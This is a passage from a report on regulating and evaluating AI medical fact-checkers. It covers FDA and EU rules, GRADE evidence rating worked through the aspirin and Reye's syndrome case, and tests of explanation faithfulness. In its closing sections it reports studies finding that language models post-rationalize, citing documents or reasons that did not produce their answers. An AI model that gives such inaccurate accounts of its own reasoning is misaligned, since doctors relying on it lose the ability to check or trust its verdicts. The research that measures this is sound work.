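The tool easily meets Criterion 1 if it works only with text. If a doctor could upload an ECG trace and ask whether it supports the claim "this patient has atrial fibrillation", the tool would be analysing a pattern and would fail the criterion.

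Whether a checker meets Criterion 2 depends on its sources. Guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and approved drug labelling all qualify. The FDA is more wary of information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". A checker that searches the open web could have trouble meeting the criterion, as could one that uses a knowledge graph with no recorded sources for its facts.

Whether the tool meets Criterion 3 depends on how it words its output. The FDA's list of acceptable software includes a program that warns a clinician not to prescribe certain beta blockers to a patient with asthma. The statement "The evidence refutes the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections" is similar but less directive, because it does not concern a particular patient. "Stop this child's aspirin" would be a treatment instruction, and it could be a bad one for the child with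 Kawasaki disease.

The word "refuted" on its own would fail criterion 4. To meet it, the developer would need to state who the tool is for, explain how it searches and report how accurately it judged different types of claim. With each verdict, the tool would need to show the evidence and its gaps. For instance, it could show that it had read only abstracts or had found no studies in children under five.

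The recommendation about patient-specific information is hard to apply to a tool that usually has no information about the patient. At best, it can describe the people in the studies precisely enough for the doctor to compare them with the patient.

The FDA also says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Ji and colleagues' text checker did not meet this standard when it scored the aspirin claim as almost certainly supported. No developer can guarantee that a search will find everything important, but showing the search gives a doctor a chance to notice what is missing.

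### Why a patient's fact-checker is different

If the developer offers the same tool, with the same evidence, to parents, it no longer meets criterion 3, however well it explains its recommendations, because that criterion covers only recommendations to health care professionals. The FDA states that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

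In practice, many such products may still face little regulation. The FDA has separate policies for mobile apps and low-risk wellness products, under which it chooses not to enforce some requirements. It is also debatable whether a verdict on a news story is a "recommendation". Telling the public that a headline about vitamin D overstates a trial is different from telling a parent whether to give a feverish child aspirin. The January guidance focuses on tools for professionals and does little to clarify which verdicts count as recommendations.

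Regulators have a good reason to treat patients differently from doctors. A doctor can usually judge whether a quoted guideline is current and covers the case. Many parents can't, so the quotation protects them less. But no equivalent of criterion 4 specifies what an explanation should contain for patients and parents, the people who most need a clear one.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

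In August 2026, the FDA requested views on generative AI devices in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency's page for the paper stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy. Any resulting guidance may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper about AI devices in 2019 and did not issue its main guidance until years later.

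No one can test a chatbot on every question, so the paper's central idea is to assess these products somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who are not tested on every case they might see. The FDA is considering a set of standard tests, followed by trials in more realistic conditions, which could range from running the software on past patient data to a prospective clinical study. Riskier products would need more evidence.

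Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that the standard tests might cover. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, and it has campaigned for some of the ideas in the paper, so its enthusiasm needs some discounting. None of the ten areas has "explanation" in its title, but several bear on whether a checker's reasons are any good:

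- Calibration, where false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.
- Communication, which includes whether the software encourages automation bias.
- Reliability, which includes whether the answer survives repeated runs and rewording of the question.
- Clinical knowledge, including current guidelines, contraindications and special groups of patients.

The aspirin example would be a good test of calibration, because the text checker's confidence in a dangerous claim would itself be a fault. Such tests would provide the kind of reliability evidence that Durán and Jongsma have in mind, but a doctor still would not know from them which verdicts to doubt.

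The proposals do not replace criterion 4. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the FDA's paper leaves the existing policy on decision support unchanged. The paper carries over the concern about whether users know enough to evaluate an output independently. The FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk for this reason, and whether products for generalists raise similar questions. It also notes that a conversation can begin with general information and gradually become more directive. According to Innolitics, the paper says that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive.

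A conversational fact-checker could easily drift from checking claims to recommending treatment. For example, a parent might ask whether aspirin is safe for children with flu, then mention a two-year-old with a fever of 39°C, then ask what to give instead.

Covington points out that the paper does not settle which generative AI tools are devices. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the paper's proposed tests are largely ordinary verification and validation under new names. She also objects that the paper does not explain how developers should set the standards a product must meet, which she thinks should come before any discussion of testing. This is a serious gap for a fact-checker, because someone has to decide which verdict is correct before anyone can score the tool.

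There is little precedent to fill these gaps. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA had cleared one product built on a language model, UpDoc, in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath. That design avoids much of the difficulty because the developer can show the protocol, but a fact-checker that has to weigh conflicting studies has no such protocol.

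### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. A tool that only compares general statements with the literature may not count as a medical device, in which case these duties would not apply to it.

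Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output. These requirements mostly concern the product as a whole, and they are less specific than criterion 4 about the evidence for an individual output.

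Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or override the result. A checker that returned only the word "refuted" would hardly meet this aim, because doctors would have no grounds for overriding it. But the article does not list what information doctors should be shown.

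Neither article yet applies to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would allow a delay until 2 August 2028.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right applies only to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public services. Being a medical device does not put a system on that list, so a patient could not normally use the right to find out how a doctor's AI fact-checker influenced a decision.

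The EU's data protection law contains an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests.

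The ruling would rarely apply to a medical fact-checker, which normally uses no personal data and leaves the decision to a doctor, but it still helps show what a good explanation looks like. The court wanted an account of what had actually happened, in a form the person could use, and did not think disclosing the algorithm would provide one. For the aspirin claim, the equivalent of changing the data might be a note that the verdict would differ for an adult.

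### Health-record software, the UK and the WHO

Separate US rules apply to certified electronic health-record systems, whether or not a tool inside them is a medical device. Since January 2025, these systems have had to give users access to "source attributes", which are standard facts about the decision-support tools supplied by the system's developer. Tools that learn from data have 31 attributes, on subjects such as intended use, training data, validation and fairness. For tools that apply published evidence, the attributes include a citation for the source. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the AI-tool requirements, which it likened to "model cards", as part of a broader effort to cut regulation.

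This transparency is entirely about the product. A hospital could learn from it that a checker's developers had validated the checker only on adults, which would be valuable to know before buying it. A doctor would still not know why the checker had rejected a particular claim.

In 2024, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada that distinguish transparency from explainability. They define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its logic when available, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The principles are advisory, and the phrase "when available" allows for cases where developers cannot describe how a model reached its output.

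In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization also acknowledges a possible trade-off between full explainability and accuracy, though it calls for systems to be explainable according to the capacity of the people receiving the explanation.

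## How medical experts check a claim, and where they disagree

The FDA wants clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and medicine already has a routine for setting it out. To check a claim about a treatment, an expert turns it into a precise question, finds studies that address it, decides how much to trust them and considers whether they apply to the patient. An AI checker's reasoning path should contain the same steps, though experts who follow them carefully can still reach different verdicts.

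### Turning a claim into a question

Experts usually split a question about treatment into four parts, abbreviated as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, gives detailed guidance on doing this before judging any evidence. Splitting up the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections shows how much it leaves out:

- The population is children with viral infections, but the claim gives no ages and doesn't name the infections.
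- The intervention is aspirin, at an unknown dose and for an unknown time.
- The comparator is missing. It could be no treatment, or another fever medicine such as paracetamol.
- The outcome is "safe", which could refer to anything from an upset stomach to death. An expert would name the harms that matter, starting with Reye's syndrome.

The answer can depend on what a treatment is compared with, which is easy to overlook. Even a tiny risk from aspirin is hard to justify for a feverish child who could take paracetamol instead, but the same risk may be worth taking when the alternative is a clot in a coronary artery.

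Experts call evidence indirect when a study's PICO differs substantially from that of the question. In an example from *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), the developers of a guideline on childhood pancreatitis found very little evidence about antibiotics in children, so they searched for studies of adults and based their recommendation on those. The article warns that guideline panels sometimes conclude that there is "no evidence" about children when they could have used evidence from adults, with less certainty.

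### How experts rate the evidence

A randomised controlled trial assigns treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Observational studies lack this protection. A cohort study follows people who did and did not receive a treatment and compares what happens to them. A case-control study starts with people who did and did not develop an illness and compares what each group had taken. A case series describes only treated patients and has no comparison group.

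GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A high rating means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trials start at high and observational studies at low, because treated and untreated people may differ in ways that statistics cannot fully correct. Case series almost always drop to very low.

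Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five problems, which BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists:

- Risk of bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they received.
- Imprecision, often because a study had too few patients.
- Inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness, when the studies do not match the question.
- Publication bias, when unfavourable results never appear.

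Publication bias is a particular problem for a checker that judges abstracts one at a time, because it could read every published abstract correctly and still misjudge a drug. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. Of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive.

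Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies. They consider raising it by one level if a treatment more than doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five, because hidden differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain such a large effect. They can also raise the rating if larger doses produce larger effects, though this pattern can mislead. Several studies once found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to develop pancreatic cancer. The cause turned out to be smoking, since heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

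The ratings still depend on judgement, and BMJ Best Practice accepts that two people might reasonably rate the same evidence differently. But GRADE lets them see which of the five problems they disagree about.

### The evidence on aspirin and Reye's syndrome

The evidence against aspirin comes from observational studies, because no doctor could ethically give it to half of a group of feverish children to see how many developed an often fatal disease.

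*Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* traces the evidence on aspirin and Reye's syndrome back to a 1963 case series of 21 children at one Australian hospital, 17 of whom died. A letter two years later suggested a link with salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin. Doctors had only a suspicion until *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use* (1980) compared seven patients with 16 classmates who had been ill in the same flu outbreak. The patients had taken more medicines containing salicylates, but no more of other medicines. They were also more likely to have had a documented fever, so sicker children may simply have taken more aspirin.

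A later study, *New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome association* (1989), tested whether faulty memories, biased diagnoses or selective reporting by hospitals could have produced the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. The researchers matched 24 patients with 48 other children whose early symptoms had been equally severe. Of the patients, 88% had taken aspirin before developing Reye's syndrome, compared with 17% of the other children. The odds of having taken aspirin were therefore about 7 to 1 among the patients and 1 to 5 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 35.

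Under GRADE, this evidence starts at low. The odds ratio of 35 supports raising it by one level, to moderate, rather than two, because the study was small and its 95% confidence interval (4.2 to 288) rules out an odds ratio below two but not one below five. There is also evidence that the risk depends on the dose. NEJM Clinician's *Aspirin Reye's syndrome dose response relation* (1988) summarises an analysis in which even low doses were associated with a sevenfold increase in risk. A panel could defend a rating of moderate or high.

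Some experts reject the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. *Is aspirin a cause of Reye's syndrome?* argues that the syndrome also disappeared from countries where children continued to take aspirin, and that it was probably either a passing viral mutation or a set of unrecognised metabolic disorders. US cases fell from 555 in 1980 to fewer than 37 a year from 1987, after official warnings in 1980 and 1982 and compulsory warning labels from 1986, according to the CDC (1999), the US public health agency. This fall is a popular argument for the link, but the warnings may deserve less of the credit if the syndrome also disappeared where children kept taking aspirin. The objection still doesn't explain why children who developed Reye's syndrome were so much more likely to have taken aspirin than equally ill children who didn't develop it. Even a doctor persuaded by the objection could conclude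 only that the danger is unproven, not that aspirin is safe.

An expert would also mention that Reye's syndrome is rare. The odds ratio shows how much aspirin raises the risk, but not how large the risk is, and the CDC researchers thought that for every case there might be many other children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox and did not develop the syndrome. Doctors advise against aspirin for these children because the harm is severe and other medicines treat fever. A knowledge graph that joined aspirin to Reye's syndrome with a single edge would omit this reasoning.

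### Why some children should still take aspirin

About a quarter of children with untreated Kawasaki disease develop widened or bulging coronary arteries. *Update on Diagnosis and Management of Kawasaki Disease* (Jone, Tremoulet and colleagues, 2024), an American Heart Association statement, recommends treating standard cases with immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood) and aspirin. Children traditionally take a moderate or high dose of aspirin, 30 to 100 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, until the fever ends. They then take 3 to 5 mg per kilogram a day to prevent clots, usually until six to eight weeks after they fell ill.

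If one of these children catches flu, what the doctor should do depends on the aspirin dose. *Revised recommendations of the Italian Society of Pediatrics about the general management of Kawasaki disease* advises doctors to replace medium or high doses during flu or chickenpox. It says low doses have not been linked to Reye's syndrome, but still tells parents to contact the doctor promptly. The sevenfold increase at "low doses" may not contradict this, because the example NEJM Clinician gives is two 325 mg tablets a day for a child weighing 40 kg, or about 16 mg per kilogram, which is at least three times the low dose for Kawasaki disease. A checker that matched the words "low dose" would still report a conflict.

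A checker that accepted only randomised trials would find none that gave aspirin to children with flu to see whether it caused Reye's syndrome. It might then return "not enough evidence", which a parent could easily take to mean that there is no known danger.

If it also ignored the population, it might settle on *Intravenous Immunoglobulin Alone for Coronary Artery Lesion Treatment of Kawasaki Disease* (Kuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a trial that compared immunoglobulin alone with immunoglobulin plus high-dose aspirin in 134 children. Six weeks later, 1.5% of the children given immunoglobulin alone and 2.9% of those also given aspirin had abnormal coronary arteries, and the researchers concluded that high-dose aspirin added nothing useful.

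This trial provides very little evidence about whether aspirin is safe during a viral infection. Only 69 of the children took the high dose. Even if none of them had developed Reye's syndrome, the result would have been statistically compatible with a risk of about 4%, which would be very high for such a disease. The trial also didn't show that children with Kawasaki disease can do without aspirin, because all the children were meant to take a low dose after the fever ended. The paper's summary of key points doesn't mention this low dose, and a checker could easily miss it.

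### Five experts and the same ten abstracts

Experts can draw on decades of research to judge the aspirin claim, but most online health claims are vaguer and less studied. In a paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Joseph and colleagues asked how well experts could check such claims if they worked roughly as an automated checker does.

Five clinical experts, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, checked claims from a collection of 22,000 Reddit posts about 24 health conditions. For each claim, they saw the original post, a summary of its population, intervention and outcome, and ten abstracts that software had retrieved from a database of randomised trials. They judged how well each abstract matched the claim and whether it supported or refuted it. Then they chose one of six overall labels and explained their choice in about 100 words. They could also give a separate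 verdict based on their own expertise.

The experts assessed 20 claims in three rounds. Agreement was poor, so before the last round the researchers improved the search, clarified the instructions and removed claims that a language model had classified as impossible to test ethically in a trial. The table shows how much the experts agreed on the final five claims. Kappa measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than expected by chance. Joseph and colleagues considered about 0.5 a reasonable target.

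| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the intervention matched | 0.714 |
| Whether the population matched | 0.416 |
| Whether the outcome matched | 0.200 |
| Whether an abstract supported or refuted the claim | 0.170 |
| Whether an abstract was relevant overall | 0.155 |
| Overall verdict, from the abstracts | 0.124 |
| Overall verdict, from their own expertise | −0.184 |

The experts usually agreed on whether a trial tested the right treatment, but not on whether it measured the right result or what it implied for the claim. If a checker shows how it matched each part of the PICO, a doctor can see where their judgement would differ.

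The kappa of 0.124 makes the disagreement over verdicts look worse than it was. The experts mostly agreed that they could not check the claims. They chose "No Relevant Abstracts" in 20 of the 25 judgements, and all five experts did so on three of the five claims. When one label accounts for 80% of the answers, two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree at least 64% of the time. Kappa discounts this chance agreement, so one or two differences can bring it close to zero.

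In an earlier round, experts checked a claim from a person with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, who wrote that a doctor had recommended the steroid prednisone to reduce inflammation in the kidneys. From the same ten abstracts, one expert concluded that the evidence supported the claim, another that the evidence partially refuted it, and a third that none of the evidence was relevant. The third expert had noticed that every group in every trial took prednisone, so the trials could show only what other drugs added to it. Joseph and colleagues had left the comparator out of their summaries because people rarely mention one in a claim, but in this case it was the information an expert most needed.

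### Why the experts could not verify most of the claims

Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why a trial may be unable to settle a claim:

- The claim contains no intervention to test.
- The intervention would be unethical to test, as with smoking.
- A trial would be impractical because the combination is too specific. One person asked whether grapefruit changes how two particular epilepsy drugs work.
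- A trial would be possible, but the answer would be of too little use to medicine for anyone to run it.

For these reasons, a trial may not exist even when other evidence does. A trial of the aspirin claim would be unethical, so the researchers' filter would presumably have removed the claim, yet case-control studies provide fairly good evidence on it. GRADE also allows for treatments whose effects are so obvious that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction.

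Many claims were also too vague to check. One person with cystic fibrosis had read that pineapple juice was "good for sinus issues" but didn't say whether relief should take hours or weeks. Another, who has ADHD, wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping periods.

The writer of the herb claim said her ADHD medication seemed to stop working for the last ten days of each menstrual cycle, and she hoped herbs might help. The experts thought she was wrong that her cycle affected the drug, but they disagreed about whether a verdict on the herbs should take that into account. A checker might correctly find that a herb makes periods more regular, but leave her with the same problem and more confidence in a mistaken explanation.

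The experts could agree on a claim's meaning and the facts but still disagree about how serious an error was. For example, if pineapple juice helps a little but slowly, the claim that it works within days could be seen as a minor exaggeration or a dangerous falsehood. Joseph and colleagues think both views are reasonable. They also report that experts who chose different labels often wrote similar explanations and accepted each other's as valid. They didn't measure this, but if it holds up, it is a good argument for showing the reasons as well as the label.

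### How far the results apply to other claims

The final round covered only five claims from two Reddit forums, one for ADHD and one for cystic fibrosis, and Joseph and colleagues warn against overgeneralising. Three of the claims were about possible side effects of prescribed drugs, such as dandruff from a cystic fibrosis treatment. A doctor would normally look for these in drug labelling, case reports and safety monitoring, but the experts had only trial abstracts.

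The search was also weak. In a small test beforehand, a medical expert rated the relevance of the abstracts it found at 1.7 on average, where 1 meant irrelevant and 2 somewhat relevant. The experts couldn't run their own searches, so their 20 judgements of "No Relevant Abstracts" apply only to the ten abstracts they were given, and more relevant ones may exist.

Many medical claims can be settled. In HealthFC, specialists supported or refuted 327 of the 750 claims after a proper search. Doctors are likely to ask a checker more precise questions than people on Reddit do, and they can supply a missing age or dose. The experiment is good evidence against giving a one-word verdict on any sentence posted online, but much weaker evidence against checking a specific claim about a well-studied drug.

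### Asking questions before giving a verdict

Joseph and colleagues conclude that a fact-checker should behave more like a doctor in conversation with a patient. It would ask what the person means, look for evidence and, if it found none, suggest a related question that research can answer. If there were no such question, it would abstain from giving a verdict. Where experts disagree, it would present their views. It would use weaker evidence, such as case reports, only if it couldn't find a helpful question that stronger evidence could answer, and it would explain its limitations.

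Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and the researchers acknowledge that conversation could make checking slower and harder to scale. But with the aspirin claim, a single question would help the checker decide how to respond. If it asks why the child is taking aspirin, "for a fever" calls for a clear warning, while "for Kawasaki disease" calls for a question about the dose. A busy doctor may not want to answer questions, so the checker could instead give a verdict for each likely meaning. The researchers suggest something similar, but say that matching the answers to what the person wanted to know would take more research.

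### What to show when there is no clear verdict

A checker that abstains should say why, because "not enough evidence" covers several situations that call for different responses from a doctor:

- If the claim is too vague, the path should identify the missing detail, such as the dose or the time frame, so that the doctor can supply it.
- If the search found nothing, the path should list the sources and types of study it covered. A doctor who sees "randomised trials only" beside a claim about a rare harm will know to look elsewhere.
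- If the only studies are of other patients, the path should show them and describe the mismatch. Evidence from adults may be the best there is for a child.
- If relevant studies exist but are weak or contradictory, the path should give the certainty rating and the reasons for it.

When experts disagree, the path should show the step where they disagree. The experts who judged the prednisone claim disagreed about whether trials in which everyone took the drug could count as evidence for or against it. A doctor can settle that by looking at the comparison groups. Experts disagree about the pineapple juice claim partly because they differ on how much a small exaggeration matters, which more trials would not resolve. For that claim, the path should state how much the juice helps and how quickly, as far as anyone knows, and let the doctor decide how strongly to correct the patient.

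## What makes an explanation reliable

A reasoning path can contain every step an expert would take and still be unreliable. The guideline it quotes may be out of date, or the checker may have reached its verdict without using the guideline at all. A test that catches one of these faults can easily miss the other, so it helps to separate five properties:

| Property | Definition | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
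| Faithfulness | The explanation reflects what actually produced the verdict | Remove or alter the cited evidence and see whether the verdict changes |
| Plausibility | The explanation convinces the person who reads it | Ask the intended readers to rate explanations of both right and wrong verdicts |
| Medical soundness | The evidence and steps shown justify the verdict by the standards of medicine | Ask experts to check every source and every step |
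| Completeness | The explanation omits nothing that would change a competent reader's view of the verdict | Ask an expert to search independently and list what is missing |
| Stability | The explanation stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter | Reword the claim, reorder the evidence or repeat the run, then compare the sources and steps |

Some researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the text a model received, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this causes confusion. A checker that summarises an abstract accurately is faithful in this sense, even if the abstract had no effect on its verdict.

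### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept blurring the existing distinction between faithful and plausible explanations and should test for each separately. They worried most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. For example, a false account of how software predicts reoffending might lead a judge to rely on the software.

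They also argued that people cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. A program could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works.

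Researchers still confuse faithfulness with soundness. In part of *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), clinicians rated the faithfulness of chatbots' answers to patients. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, those ratings measured something closer to soundness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the words that most influenced three language models with the words that people had marked as important. They found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and agreement with people.

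A plausibility test needs to include wrong verdicts, because an explanation that makes a wrong verdict convincing does harm. It also needs doctors as readers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may impress a layperson when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is flawed.

Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanations a "unicorn" because any explanation short enough to read has to leave out some of what the model did. They asked for a graded measure of faithfulness instead. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its purpose.

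### Refining the definition

Later the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". Its main example was a system in which one part selects pieces of text and a second part, which sees only that selection, chooses a label. VeriSci works much like this. Researchers often consider such a system faithful by design because they know exactly what text the second part used.

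However, the first part may effectively make the decision and pass it on in code. It could select sentences from the start of an abstract when the claim is true and from the end when it is false. The label would then depend on the selection, as a faithful explanation requires, but a doctor reading the sentences would not learn why the claim was labelled true or false. The researchers could predict one film-review classifier's answer 69% of the time from the positions of the selected words alone, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the system used such a code, but nothing in its design prevented it. The researchers concluded that an explanation must also match what people take it to mean.

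Wallat, Heuss and colleagues adapted the idea of faithfulness to citations, which matter most for a fact-checker, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to make the statement. If the model already has an answer and then looks for a document to match it, the citation meets only the first two conditions. The researchers call this post-rationalization.

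To look for it, they copied short phrases from a model's answers into documents that didn't support those answers. For the aspirin claim, this would mean pasting "Reye's syndrome" at the end of an abstract about sprained ankles. If the checker then cited that abstract, it would probably be matching words rather than using evidence. The model they tested cited the altered documents in 12% to 57% of cases, depending on the type of document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a later study, added a control and found that about one in seven citations were unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

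### Measuring faithfulness by removing evidence

The standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. One dataset consists of clinical trial reports and another of claims to fact-check. Let x be all the evidence, r the sentences that the explanation cites, and m(x) the probability that the model assigns to its original verdict when given x. The model always receives the claim along with the evidence.

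comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a checker refutes the aspirin claim with a probability of 0.90 and cites two sentences from a guideline about Reye's syndrome. Without those sentences, the probability of "refuted" falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With only those sentences, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score means that removing the other evidence barely reduces the checker's confidence. These scores suggest that the verdict depended heavily on the cited sentences and hardly needed anything else.

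If removing the two sentences instead leaves the probability at 0.88, comprehensiveness is only 0.02, but the model may still have used them. Another retrieved passage, such as the warning on an aspirin packet, may contain the same information, or the model may have learned about Reye's syndrome during training. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models can keep giving an answer from memory after researchers remove the information it supposedly came from.

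A tester can distinguish these possibilities by removing every passage that mentions Reye's syndrome. If the probability falls to 0.30, the checker used the evidence but had more than one source for the same fact. If the probability barely changes, the tester can remove all the evidence. If the checker still refutes the claim with a probability of 0.88, it did not need any of the documents it retrieved, and its citation is unfaithful even if the quotation is accurate.

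Sufficiency has a similar weakness. If the model would give "refuted" a probability of 0.80 with no evidence, then cited sentences that raise it to 0.85 have added only 0.05. Basu and Chakraborty correct for this by dividing the confidence that the cited text adds by the confidence that all the text adds. Here, that gives (0.85 − 0.80) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.5, so the citation accounts for half of what the evidence contributed. If the probability without evidence were 0.20, the result would be 0.93.

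Tests that remove one piece of evidence at a time are hard to interpret when the evidence is redundant. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models medical exam questions, then deleted the clinical concepts each model had cited, one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the figure was lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the models use shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But an easy question may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so that deleting any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Deletions changed more answers on harder questions, which is consistent with both explanations.

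Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict. An argument may need the statement "Aspirin is a salicylate" even though that statement alone doesn't refute the claim. A guideline's warning may be enough to refute the claim, but the argument can do without it if a second guideline repeats it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

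They conclude that "faithful" has no single correct measure until someone decides what an explanation is meant to convey about the model. Their example is the letter that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which narrows the choice of measure but does not settle it. A fact-checker's developer has no such rule and would have to decide whether a citation means "the verdict depended on this", "this is enough to justify the verdict" or just "this is relevant". Doctors will probably assume at least one of the two stronger meanings unless told otherwise.

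### The objection that altered evidence is unfamiliar to the model

The main objection to these measures is that deleting text creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar form of the remaining text.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the objection. They argue that, for a single trained model, the change to the input clearly caused the change in the output. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

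Their stronger argument is that a model has learned nothing about how to treat unfamiliar input, so its response may depend on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Readers expect a faithfulness score to show what the model learned from its data, but it may partly reflect these factors instead.

Their solution is to train the model on some inputs with most of the words removed, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The method is reasonable for a developer training a checker from scratch but of little use to a hospital that has bought one. Testers can also remove the supposedly important text and retrain the model, but as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) explains, the result would no longer describe the model in use.

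Basu and Chakraborty improve the comparison without changing the model. They test the cited text against 50 random selections of the same size to see whether it matters more, first deleting the other words, then replacing them. In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". This explanation beats 92% of the random selections when the researchers delete the other words, but only 68% when they replace them.

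Comparing against the removal of random text makes a large difference. Basu and Chakraborty applied their own test and ERASER-style scores to the step-by-step reasoning of ten language models, and the results conflicted in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, the ERASER-style score was favourable and theirs was not, often because removing almost any text lowered the model's confidence. For the aspirin claim, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.30 would mean little if removing two random sentences lowered it to 0.35.

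The objection is probably less serious for tests of fact-checkers than for the many experiments here that use short reviews, because a set of retrieved passages still looks ordinary with one missing, while a review reduced to two adjectives does not. Testers can therefore reduce the problem by removing whole passages, though they then learn less about which sentence mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

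### Testing soundness, completeness and stability

Expert judgement is the only good test of whether an explanation is medically sound, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation is faithful to how the checker reached its verdict. Reviewers should first see the evidence without the verdict and decide what it supports. They can then check that each source exists, contains the quotation, remains current and matches the claim's population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The experts in Joseph and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same abstracts, so at least two people should review each reasoning path and record the step at which they differ.

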